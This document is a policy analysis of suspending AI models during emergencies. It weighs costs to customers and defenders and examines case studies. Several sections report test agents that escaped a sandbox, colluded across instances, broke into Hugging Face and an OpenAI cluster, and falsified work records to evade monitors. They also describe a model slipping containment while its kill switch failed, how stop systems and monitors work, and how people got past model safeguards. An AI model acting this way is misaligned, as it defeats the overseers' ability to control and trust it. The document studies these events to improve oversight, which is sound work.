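Programmers could leave Fable 5 within a day because they choose their own tools. A company that has built a product on one model has more to change, because it has written its instructions to suit that model, tested the results and perhaps promised customers a certain quality.

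A second supplier is a much less useful fallback if the same fault or government order would cut off both. A firm might buy Claude through Amazon and also use a writing app without knowing that the app runs on Claude. Different AI companies can also share a weak point. Oh and colleagues note that when Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage in November 2025, ChatGPT went down along with other services around the world.

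Public bodies may find it even harder to switch. A tax office can't put citizens' records into another chatbot until it has approved the new supplier, which may take months. The people who use public services can't go elsewhere either. Someone waiting for a disability payment has only one office to deal with, whereas a customer whose shop has lost its AI assistant can use another shop.

Short interruptions can do lasting damage to trust. The Internet Society argues that shutdowns undermine confidence in the internet and make investors more hesitant, with effects that continue long after the connection returns. Hua's data may show something similar. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of the programmers' changes named Fable 5, compared with only 27% in the two weeks after it returned. Some programmers may have decided not to rely on a model that could be suspended again. But Hua had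 picked them because they tried Fable 5 in its first three days, when curiosity was high, so their use would probably have fallen anyway.

### Defenders lose the model too

A model that can find flaws in software is useful to criminals who want to break in and to programmers who want to repair the flaws first. Suspending the model takes it away from both groups. The programmers are usually certain to lose access because they use the model openly and obey the provider's rules, while some criminals may have stolen accounts or another tool ready.

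Suppose that attackers use the model to do A units of harm a week and defenders use it to prevent D units. During a suspension, the attackers keep a share a of their ability by using substitutes, and the defenders keep a share d. If p is the probability that the attackers are real, the expected weekly effect on security is:

S = p·A·(1 − a) − D·(1 − d)

Let A be 100 and D be 80, with each side keeping 30% of its ability. If the threat is certain, S is 70 − 56, or +14. If the defenders have no substitute, it is 70 − 80, or −10. If the defenders keep 30% but the attackers keep 70%, it falls to 30 − 56, or −26. And if the original threat has only a 60% chance of being real, S is 42 − 56, or −14, because defenders were also using the model against other attackers. (In the formula for the net effect, the defenders' loss belongs in c.)

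Whether a suspension hurts attackers or defenders more depends on how much each was using the model and how easily each can replace it. Attackers can try an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A bank's security team may need several approvals, but it can get them in advance. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

How much a suspension hurts defenders also depends on what is slowing them down. If a project's volunteers already have 200 reported flaws and can repair ten a week, they lose little when a model stops finding more, but they lose a great deal if the same model writes and tests the repairs. While a repair is delayed, the flaw stays open to every attacker, including those who never used the suspended model.

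The best time for a suspension, for defenders, is just after they publish a repair. They have finished their work on that flaw, and this is when attackers most want a capable model to turn the repair into an attack, as GLM-5.3 could with Firefox. The worst time is probably soon after a much stronger model comes out, when defenders are using it to search old software for flaws that attackers have not yet found. Defenders are always at different stages with different flaws, so no date suits all of them.

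Letting vetted defenders keep their access during a suspension can make it do more good than harm, if attackers don't get into their accounts. But the provider has to know who the defenders are. Its list will include a large security company, but it may omit a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of businesses use.

### Why long suspensions cost more

People who can switch to a good substitute suffer most of their losses in the first few days of a suspension, while everyone else tends to lose more each day than the day before.

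A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its staff can process 1,200 a day with an AI model and 600 without it. During a suspension, the backlog grows by 400 claims a day, and afterwards the office clears it at 200 a day. A suspension of 5 working days leaves 2,000 claims waiting, which take another 10 days to clear. A suspension of 20 days leaves 8,000, which take another 40. Across all claims, the total time spent in the backlog is 15,000 days for the short suspension and 240,000 for the long one, so a suspension four times as long causes sixteen times as much waiting.

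Businesses can also run out of money. As the January shutdown neared its end, Iran's communications minister estimated that the average internet company could survive for about 20 days, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. DW reports that by April, during the second shutdown, online businesses had lost an estimated 50–90% of their revenue and some had disappeared. The war must have caused part of this. One person explained why getting round the block didn't help: "Even if I manage to connect, my customers don't." In Cameroon, where a shutdown in the English-speaking regions lasted 94 days in 2017, firms lost contracts, dismissed staff and closed.

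Customers of a suspended AI service can still send emails and make payments, so the damage should spread more slowly. But a start-up whose only product runs on the suspended model will lose subscribers to a rival, and some won't return when access is restored. The formula's fixed weekly c is too simple for this case, because each extra week costs more than the last while adding less security.

### How to lower the cost, and who pays it

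Platformer argues that AI companies should give users several months' notice before removing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception covers most emergencies, when even a day's warning would let attackers rush to act before the suspension. Providers can still announce in advance how a suspension would work, including which model would take over, whom customers should contact and when the next decision would come. This helps attackers much less because it doesn't tell them the date.

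A fallback model helps most if customers have tested it beforehand. It can be weaker than the suspended model, and for safety it often should be. An older model may be good enough for a clinic drafting letters but useless to an attacker trying to break into a bank. Suspending only the strongest model disrupts ordinary users least when they need less ability than the misusers do, as seems to have been true of most programmers in Hua's study. A weaker fallback does little for researchers and security teams who need the strongest model for the same abilities as the attackers.

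Exemptions can protect hospitals and emergency services, but someone has to draw up the list before the emergency, and people with influence may get on it more easily. In April 2026, Iran's authorities began reconnecting favoured groups while most of the population stayed offline. Many people also depend on essential services that run on somebody else's AI account, so exempting a hospital doesn't help if the provider suspends the company that makes the hospital's software.

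All these preparations take time and money, which large organisations can spare more easily. Institutional investors cut back their trading more than private ones when ChatGPT failed, but they can also afford a second supplier. Smaller companies suffered more on the Italian stock market. In Iran, women bore the heaviest burden, as many had set up small online businesses or worked for them, according to Kaviani in *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu*. The suspension may protect different people, such as the customers of a bank that attackers had planned to rob. Users who lose out pay for that protection unless the provider or the government compensates them.

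## Which AI emergencies can be stopped at the service

The disappointing results of network shutdowns seem to count against suspending AI services too. The argument runs like this:

1. Network shutdowns have brought weak and inconsistent security gains.
2. Suspending an AI model resembles a network shutdown in the respects that matter.
3. So suspending an AI model will also bring weak security gains.

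For government-ordered shutdowns, the first premise is roughly right. The second is weaker, because people use AI models and networks for different things.

### How far a model resembles a network

An AI model can give people abilities they lack. A person who can't write malicious software, and has been getting a model to write it, may have no other way to get it if the service is suspended. A phone network, by contrast, carries messages between people who mostly know what they want to do and are able to do it. Someone who wants to burn down a shop needs petrol and matches, and his friends can still reach him in person if the phones are dead. A model can also work as an agent, a program that chooses and carries out steps on a computer with little supervision. An agent that is doing damage can't choose another step once it loses access to the model.

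These differences favour suspension, but not in every case. Some attackers need a network as much as an unskilled hacker needs a model. The gunmen in Mumbai, for example, relied on live calls from their superiors. And for the hackers OpenAI banned in 2025, losing access to its models was apparently little more than an inconvenience.

A suspension is also weaker than a shutdown because misusers can switch to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Everyone else can switch too, so they lose much less than they would in a shutdown.

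Many shutdowns also had aims other than safety, such as preventing cheating in exams, so their average effect on violence is a poor guide to measures meant to prevent harm. A company that suspends its own model loses revenue, so it has less reason to invent a danger. It may still act mainly to protect its reputation, and a government that orders a suspension may have other aims, as with shutdowns.

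An AI model can be repaired while access to it is suspended. A network comes back unchanged after a shutdown, which is why waiting seems to have worked for attackers in Pakistan.

So the second premise is true of some emergencies and false of others. A phishing gang that can write its own emails could carry on without the model, much as the crowds in Cairo found other ways to organise. An attacker who depends on one model for a skill would lose that skill, and an agent running on that model would stop running. The table separates five kinds of emergency by what a suspension would stop.

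| Emergency | What ends when the model stops answering | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do damage while a provider's model directs them | The agents' decisions | Programs they have already started |
| Identifiable accounts misuse the model | Their work with that model | The same people's work with other tools |
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | Its use on that model | Its use on any other model where it works |
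| A feature is faulty or invites abuse | New harmful output | Copies of the old output |
| Dangerous information is already out | Further help in using it | The spread of the information |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents doing damage from a provider's own computers is the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running them as agents in a sandbox, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents stuck on very hard or impossible tasks found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for help. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, although its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

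*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
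|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared system they had broken into | OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests |
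| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced it publicly |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

Stopping the tests on 19 July came too late to affect the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. According to METR, that attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended together. Stopping the tests did interrupt a different attack, in which agents had just gained control of OpenAI's own cluster.

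OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier. The advice of 27 June now looks like a bad mistake, although it may have been easy to make, because the agents were taking a hacking test and staff would have expected some activity that looked like hacking. The pause in early July is more instructive because OpenAI did then act on what it had found, revoking the agents' passwords and closing the weakness they had used. A pause gives engineers time to repair a fault, but OpenAI's engineers repaired only the part they had understood. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet by another route.

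OpenAI could not shut everything down in a single step. It blocked the test completely on 20 July and reported by 23 July that every job using that family of research models had shut down. On 29 July it found one more version, which was handling little traffic, and shut that down too.

All this happened inside OpenAI's research environment. No customer lost access, so it was not a suspension in the sense used here. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers would not have affected these agents, because they did not run through the public service. In an emergency like this, a company has to find out where the agents are running before it decides whose access to cut.

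The incident is also a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same. OpenAI later tested its models' tendency to attack infrastructure and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But the same mechanism applies to a public service. An agent that depends on a hosted model stops making decisions when the provider stops answering, even if the agent is running on a customer's laptop in another country.

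### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

By November 2026, OpenAI had built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a record of every job that uses a model to generate output, including training, testing and data processing. When someone decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds.

An agent needs repeated answers from the model. It asks what to do, carries out the step, reports the result and asks again, perhaps thousands of times. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job that has to stop. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh.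 OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables it or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the system is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent can't get around Control Room by disabling it, because that would cut off the agent too. The drawback is that an ordinary fault can halt harmless research. A provider might hesitate to build its public service the same way, because a broken safety system would then cause the same losses as an unnecessary suspension. Control Room covers only research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have a more centralised design and separate means of taking a model down.

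On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI research model got round the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Companies should therefore test the shutdown switch itself regularly, because a fault in it may not show until an emergency.

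Stopping one job also does far less harm than suspending a model, so a provider can reasonably do it on a suspicion too weak to justify shutting out its customers. By the formula for the net effect, the suspension that caused innocent users 50 units of harm a week was worthwhile only if the alarm was more than about 71% likely to be right. If stopping a single job causes 1 unit of harm and achieves the same security gain of 70, that threshold falls to 1/70, or about 1.4%.

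### What an agent leaves behind

Suspending an agent's access to a model does not undo what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent copies a small program to somebody else's server, and the program deletes a file every minute. If the provider then stops the model, the agent can make no more decisions, but the program runs without the model and will keep deleting files until someone who controls that server removes it.

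The agents at Hugging Face placed a program on the company's servers that checked every few seconds for new instructions, according to OpenAI. The program depended on the agents for those instructions, so stopping them would have left it mostly idle. However, it would still have given access to anyone else who learned how to send it instructions.

Similarly, on 19 July, agents running on a different research model within OpenAI found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a shared system, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had already stopped the earlier agents, the keys would still have been there. OpenAI then had to wipe compromised machines, remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and rebuild the affected cluster.

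An agent could go further and arrange for another model to make its decisions, for example by starting an open-weight model on a rented computer or using a stolen password for a rival's service. The research model that contacted an outside chatbot in September did so for help with a research question, which is far less serious than setting up a replacement for itself. But the incident showed that an agent can reach a second AI service from inside a sandbox. Once a working copy of the agent runs on another model, suspending the first model is no longer enough, and whoever controls the computers where the copy is running has to stop it.

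This is why O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to be careful about partners who hold the weights. It is also why an early stop is much more effective than a late one. The provider may be able to end the whole incident by itself in the first minutes, but later it may need help from a dozen companies, some of which don't yet know they are affected.

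### Misuse from accounts the provider can identify

When people rather than agents cause the harm, a provider that can identify their accounts can close them and leave everyone else connected. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It got past the model's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. A small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

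Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, so the group must have lost much of its labour when it lost its accounts. Closing them had almost no effect on other customers. Whether the group carried on with another model is unknown, as is usual after a company closes accounts. Suspending Claude for everyone would not have stopped the group from switching to a rival model, and thousands of businesses would have lost access too.

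When a group carries out an attack through many accounts, the provider may find them one at a time. Closing each account immediately warns the group, which can open new ones before the provider has found the rest. The provider could wait and close them all together, but the attack would continue in the meantime. Briefly suspending access to the service avoids this choice by stopping all the accounts at once, including those that nobody has found.

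Suspension is worth considering when a provider can't close attackers' accounts faster than they open new ones. Suppose a group has ten accounts, and the provider closes three a day while the group opens three more. This could continue for months without reducing the misuse. Suspending the service would interrupt it, but so would blocking new sign-ups for a week, which existing customers would hardly notice. The case for a full suspension is stronger if the group is stealing ordinary customers' accounts, because the attackers can hide among users the provider wants to keep.

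An hourly cap on each user's output could also help. An attack on thirty organisations needs many requests, so a cap could slow it even before the provider knew which accounts were responsible. A cap would do little against someone who needs only one good answer.

### A jailbreak that anyone can copy

Closing accounts works much less well against a new jailbreak, because anybody who reads about the technique can use it. The provider may close a hundred accounts while the instructions spread to a thousand other people. It needs to change the model or its filters, and to decide what to do until the change is ready.

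If the jailbreak unlocks only one kind of request, the provider can block that kind or pass it to a weaker model. A suspension makes more sense when the technique unlocks nearly everything, or when attackers rephrase their requests faster than engineers can update the filter. Even then, the harm stops only if the jailbreak doesn't work as well on a rival's model and no open-weight model can do the same job. (Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, which involved a reported jailbreak, raises all these questions.)

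The provider also needs some evidence that the repair works before it restores access. OpenAI had a comparable problem in 2026, although it involved an agent's own conduct rather than a jailbreak. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to work on long tasks and used by a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. The company then used the failures to design new tests and a monitoring system that follows a whole task instead of single steps.

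Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. A provider could similarly test a jailbreak repair by replaying the prompts that had worked. Such a test is necessary but fairly easy to pass, since engineers know in advance which failures they have to catch. Attackers will try new wordings, so a sensible provider would also ask outsiders who had not seen the repair to try to break it.

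### A feature that does the harm

An AI emergency can come from one feature rather than the whole model. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly below the victim's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days up to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

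On 9 January, X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This probably put off many casual users, as small payments and inconveniences did with booters, and it made the remaining users easier to identify. But people who didn't pay could still edit pictures in Grok's separate app and on its website, so they could get round the restriction without switching to a competitor.

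A few days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. This restriction came closer to the source of the harm. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that the public account was producing fewer such images, but the chatbot still made them on request in private.

The estimate of 3 million covers only the days before the first restriction, so it can't show how many images either restriction prevented. Interest in the trend might also have faded without them. Still, the change to the public account probably had some effect, because part of the harm came from publishing the image where the victim and her followers would see it. Other apps can make similar images, but they don't automatically post them in front of that audience. This makes the substitute less effective (e is lower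 in the formula), even for users determined enough to look for one.

The simplest response would have been to withdraw image editing everywhere on the first day. Users would have temporarily lost an entertaining feature, but Grok could have kept answering questions. A provider that can switch off only the harmful feature has little reason to suspend the entire model, or to leave the feature running while it develops a more precise filter.

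### Information that is already out

Suspending access helps least when the model has already given a user something dangerous, because the suspension can't take the answer back. For dangerous biological or chemical designs, O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering the model's output, which has to happen before the output reaches the user.

The same information can be much more dangerous to the public in one person's hands than in another's. A trained chemist may need only the recipe, but an amateur may fail at the third step and come back to ask why. Suspending access before then could end the amateur's attempt.

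Some information can also lose its value. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents collected passwords and similar keys and shared them with one another. OpenAI could shut down the agents and remove the copies it found, but changing a password makes every copy useless, including those nobody has found. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about keys it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Because the victim has to make these changes, a provider in this position also needs to warn the victim quickly. This remedy doesn't work for information about a pathogen, because no one can change the pathogen to make the information useless.

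### How quickly someone notices

In all five kinds of emergency, the provider can prevent only the harm that has not happened yet. If the harm occurs at a steady rate, the share of it that a stop can prevent is:

share prevented = 1 − (time to notice and decide + time to stop) ÷ time the harm would have lasted

The agents ran their first known command on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that made OpenAI act came eight days later. Cutting the time to stop them from an hour to 35 seconds would have made no difference, because noticing the attack took longer than the attack itself.

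Harm is rarely steady, so the benefit of a late suspension depends on when the damage occurs. For example, a provider might stop an attack after eight hours that would otherwise have lasted ten. If the harm is steady, the suspension prevents a fifth of it. If the total damage doubles every hour, as it might with a program that copies itself, the suspension prevents about three quarters. If the only harm is the theft of one valuable file in the first hour, the suspension prevents none.

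OpenAI reports that the agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The company's newer rules would probably be fast enough for an attack at that pace. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With 35 seconds for the stop itself, the total is about an hour.

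On 27 June, staff had an alert and an explanation for it, and the test continued. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops the job unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, so a job now stops when staff are unsure. OpenAI eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut down a job automatically. O'Brien and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they warn that automated systems can fail very rapidly.

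A one-hour response still depends on monitors detecting the emergency. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging but may be too favourable, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The agents also tried to falsify their own work records. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records could miss an agent that is better at falsifying them.

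Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to monitor only the jobs it considers risky. OpenAI did roughly this before July, and the hacking test was not among the jobs it monitored in this way.

Outsiders sometimes notice an emergency first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company found the intrusion and recognised that AI agents were behind it before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. For several days, each company had only part of the information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly stresses the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. But delays also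 occur when a victim doesn't know whom to call, and faster monitoring inside one company won't fix that. An emergency contact at each large AI provider, with the authority to check reports against the provider's running jobs, would cost very little by comparison.

Anyone could see the Grok images, so the delay came from deciding what to do about them. At the estimated average rate, each extra day meant about 270,000 more images.

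## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, about a day after it heard of a possible jailbreak. People still disagree about whether there was an emergency. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public and needed customers and investors to believe that Fable 5 was safe.

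### From release to takedown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless work.

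Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

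Many accounts of that Friday mention a 90-minute deadline, but some attach it to the wrong demand. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export controls. In the original New York Times report, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), the deadline applied to an earlier demand. Officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing an unspecified national security concern. The models were still running when that deadline passed at about 2:45. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

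The account of the deadline comes from people briefed on the discussions and a source at Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. If so, the call was less of a surprise than Anthropic's side suggests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, officials had demanded a full withdrawal that afternoon, so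 they got roughly what they had first asked for.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for about 19.

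### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the June directive that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, and *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, also says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts can all be true if Lutnick named a danger without linking it to the jailbreak or to any evidence.

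An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed Sacks's account.

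The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that organisation's access without needing a threat. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, in a dispute over military uses of its models. A White House official called that dispute unrelated, but it gives some reason to wonder whether another company would have been treated the same way.

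There is still a reasonable case for suspending access for a weekend as a precaution. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards might have given users access to a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Amazon had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic and little reason to exaggerate the problem. On Friday afternoon, officials could not be sure how serious the flaw was, and the assurance that it was minor came from Anthropic, which was selling the model.

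An eighteen-day suspension is harder to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the department's testing of Fable 5 had not revealed significant concerns. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could think the model very dangerous and its safeguards very good, but then the case for withdrawing it would depend on how serious the hole in those safeguards was.

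### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic tried to settle this by testing other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's 12 June statement had described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws.

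Anthropic chose these tests and published the results itself, but it has some outside support. Several officials, who had no obvious reason to help the company, told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that OpenAI's best model had the same worrying capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She was not entirely independent, because Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, and NDTV later put the number above 150, but their signatures add little unless they had seen the report too.

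However, the tests used flaws that Anthropic described as simple and already known. If every model can find these flaws, the tests can't show whether the same technique would have let Fable 5 find much harder ones. A better test would use flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. This is plausible for such a narrow technique, but rests largely on the company's own review.

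The value of the suspension depends on that missing test. Suppose attackers could have used the technique to do 100 units of harm a week and could do 95 of them with another model. The suspension would prevent 5 units a week, which even mild inconvenience to millions of customers would outweigh. If the technique could instead have unlocked hacking that did 1,000 units of harm a week, of which attackers could replace only a fifth, a suspension costing innocent users 50 units a week would be worthwhile at any probability above about 6%. (All these figures are made up.)

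On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the capability was unique to one developer or model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Nothing that Amazon is known to have demonstrated seems to be unique in this way.

Attackers could also have used a model with weaker safeguards. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but getting past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Fable 5 had a new classifier by then, so the test doesn't show how the June version would have performed. But it suggests that suspending Fable 5 alone removes one of the hardest models to misuse.

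### Why the traffic figures say little about attackers

Some customers moved during the suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* examines traffic on OpenRouter, a gateway that software developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. The paper measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The table gives each company's share of weekly traffic. Fable 5 came out at the start of the second week, and the suspension began on its fourth day.

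| Week | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI | All traffic, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 24 |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 29 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 32 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 32 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, just as the third week began, and a cheap, capable new model would have attracted users anyway. The daily figures support the launch as the explanation. In the three days between the suspension and the launch, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was still only 50 billion on the Monday. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion on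 Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 launched.

The size of Anthropic's loss doesn't match GLM's traffic well either. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even if all of that had gone to GLM, it would account for only about 15% of the roughly 2.1 trillion tokens GLM was handling by then, though Anthropic's traffic might have grown if Fable 5 had stayed available. Anthropic's traffic was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

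(GLM's share was not really zero in early June. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 would have had between 1% and 2% of the traffic, so the weekly figures seem to leave it out.)

OpenRouter is only one gateway, and its customers can change models more easily than a company with a contract and a tested product. Shares broken down by company also don't show the most common switch in Hua's study of programmers, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic makes both models.

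These figures don't separate attackers from ordinary customers. On 12 June, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. If no one was using the technique for attacks, there was no harm to shift to other models. The traffic shows that developers had other models to choose from, and an attacker would have had the same choice.

### What customers and defenders lost

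Most Fable 5 customers probably lost little, as Hua's study suggests, but some objected. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Spencer Fane points out that many contracts offer credits for a short outage and a right to end the contract after a very long one, but an 18-day outage falls between the two.

The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious, because it affected defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the cyber capabilities of allies around the world as "stunted" by the removal of the models. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired, so the size of the loss is unknown. Approved American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. Other partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating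 with the government about their access.

The jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Its users didn't need to get past Fable 5's classifiers, because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. The government's separate worry about who had access better explains the withdrawal. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos before Anthropic added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

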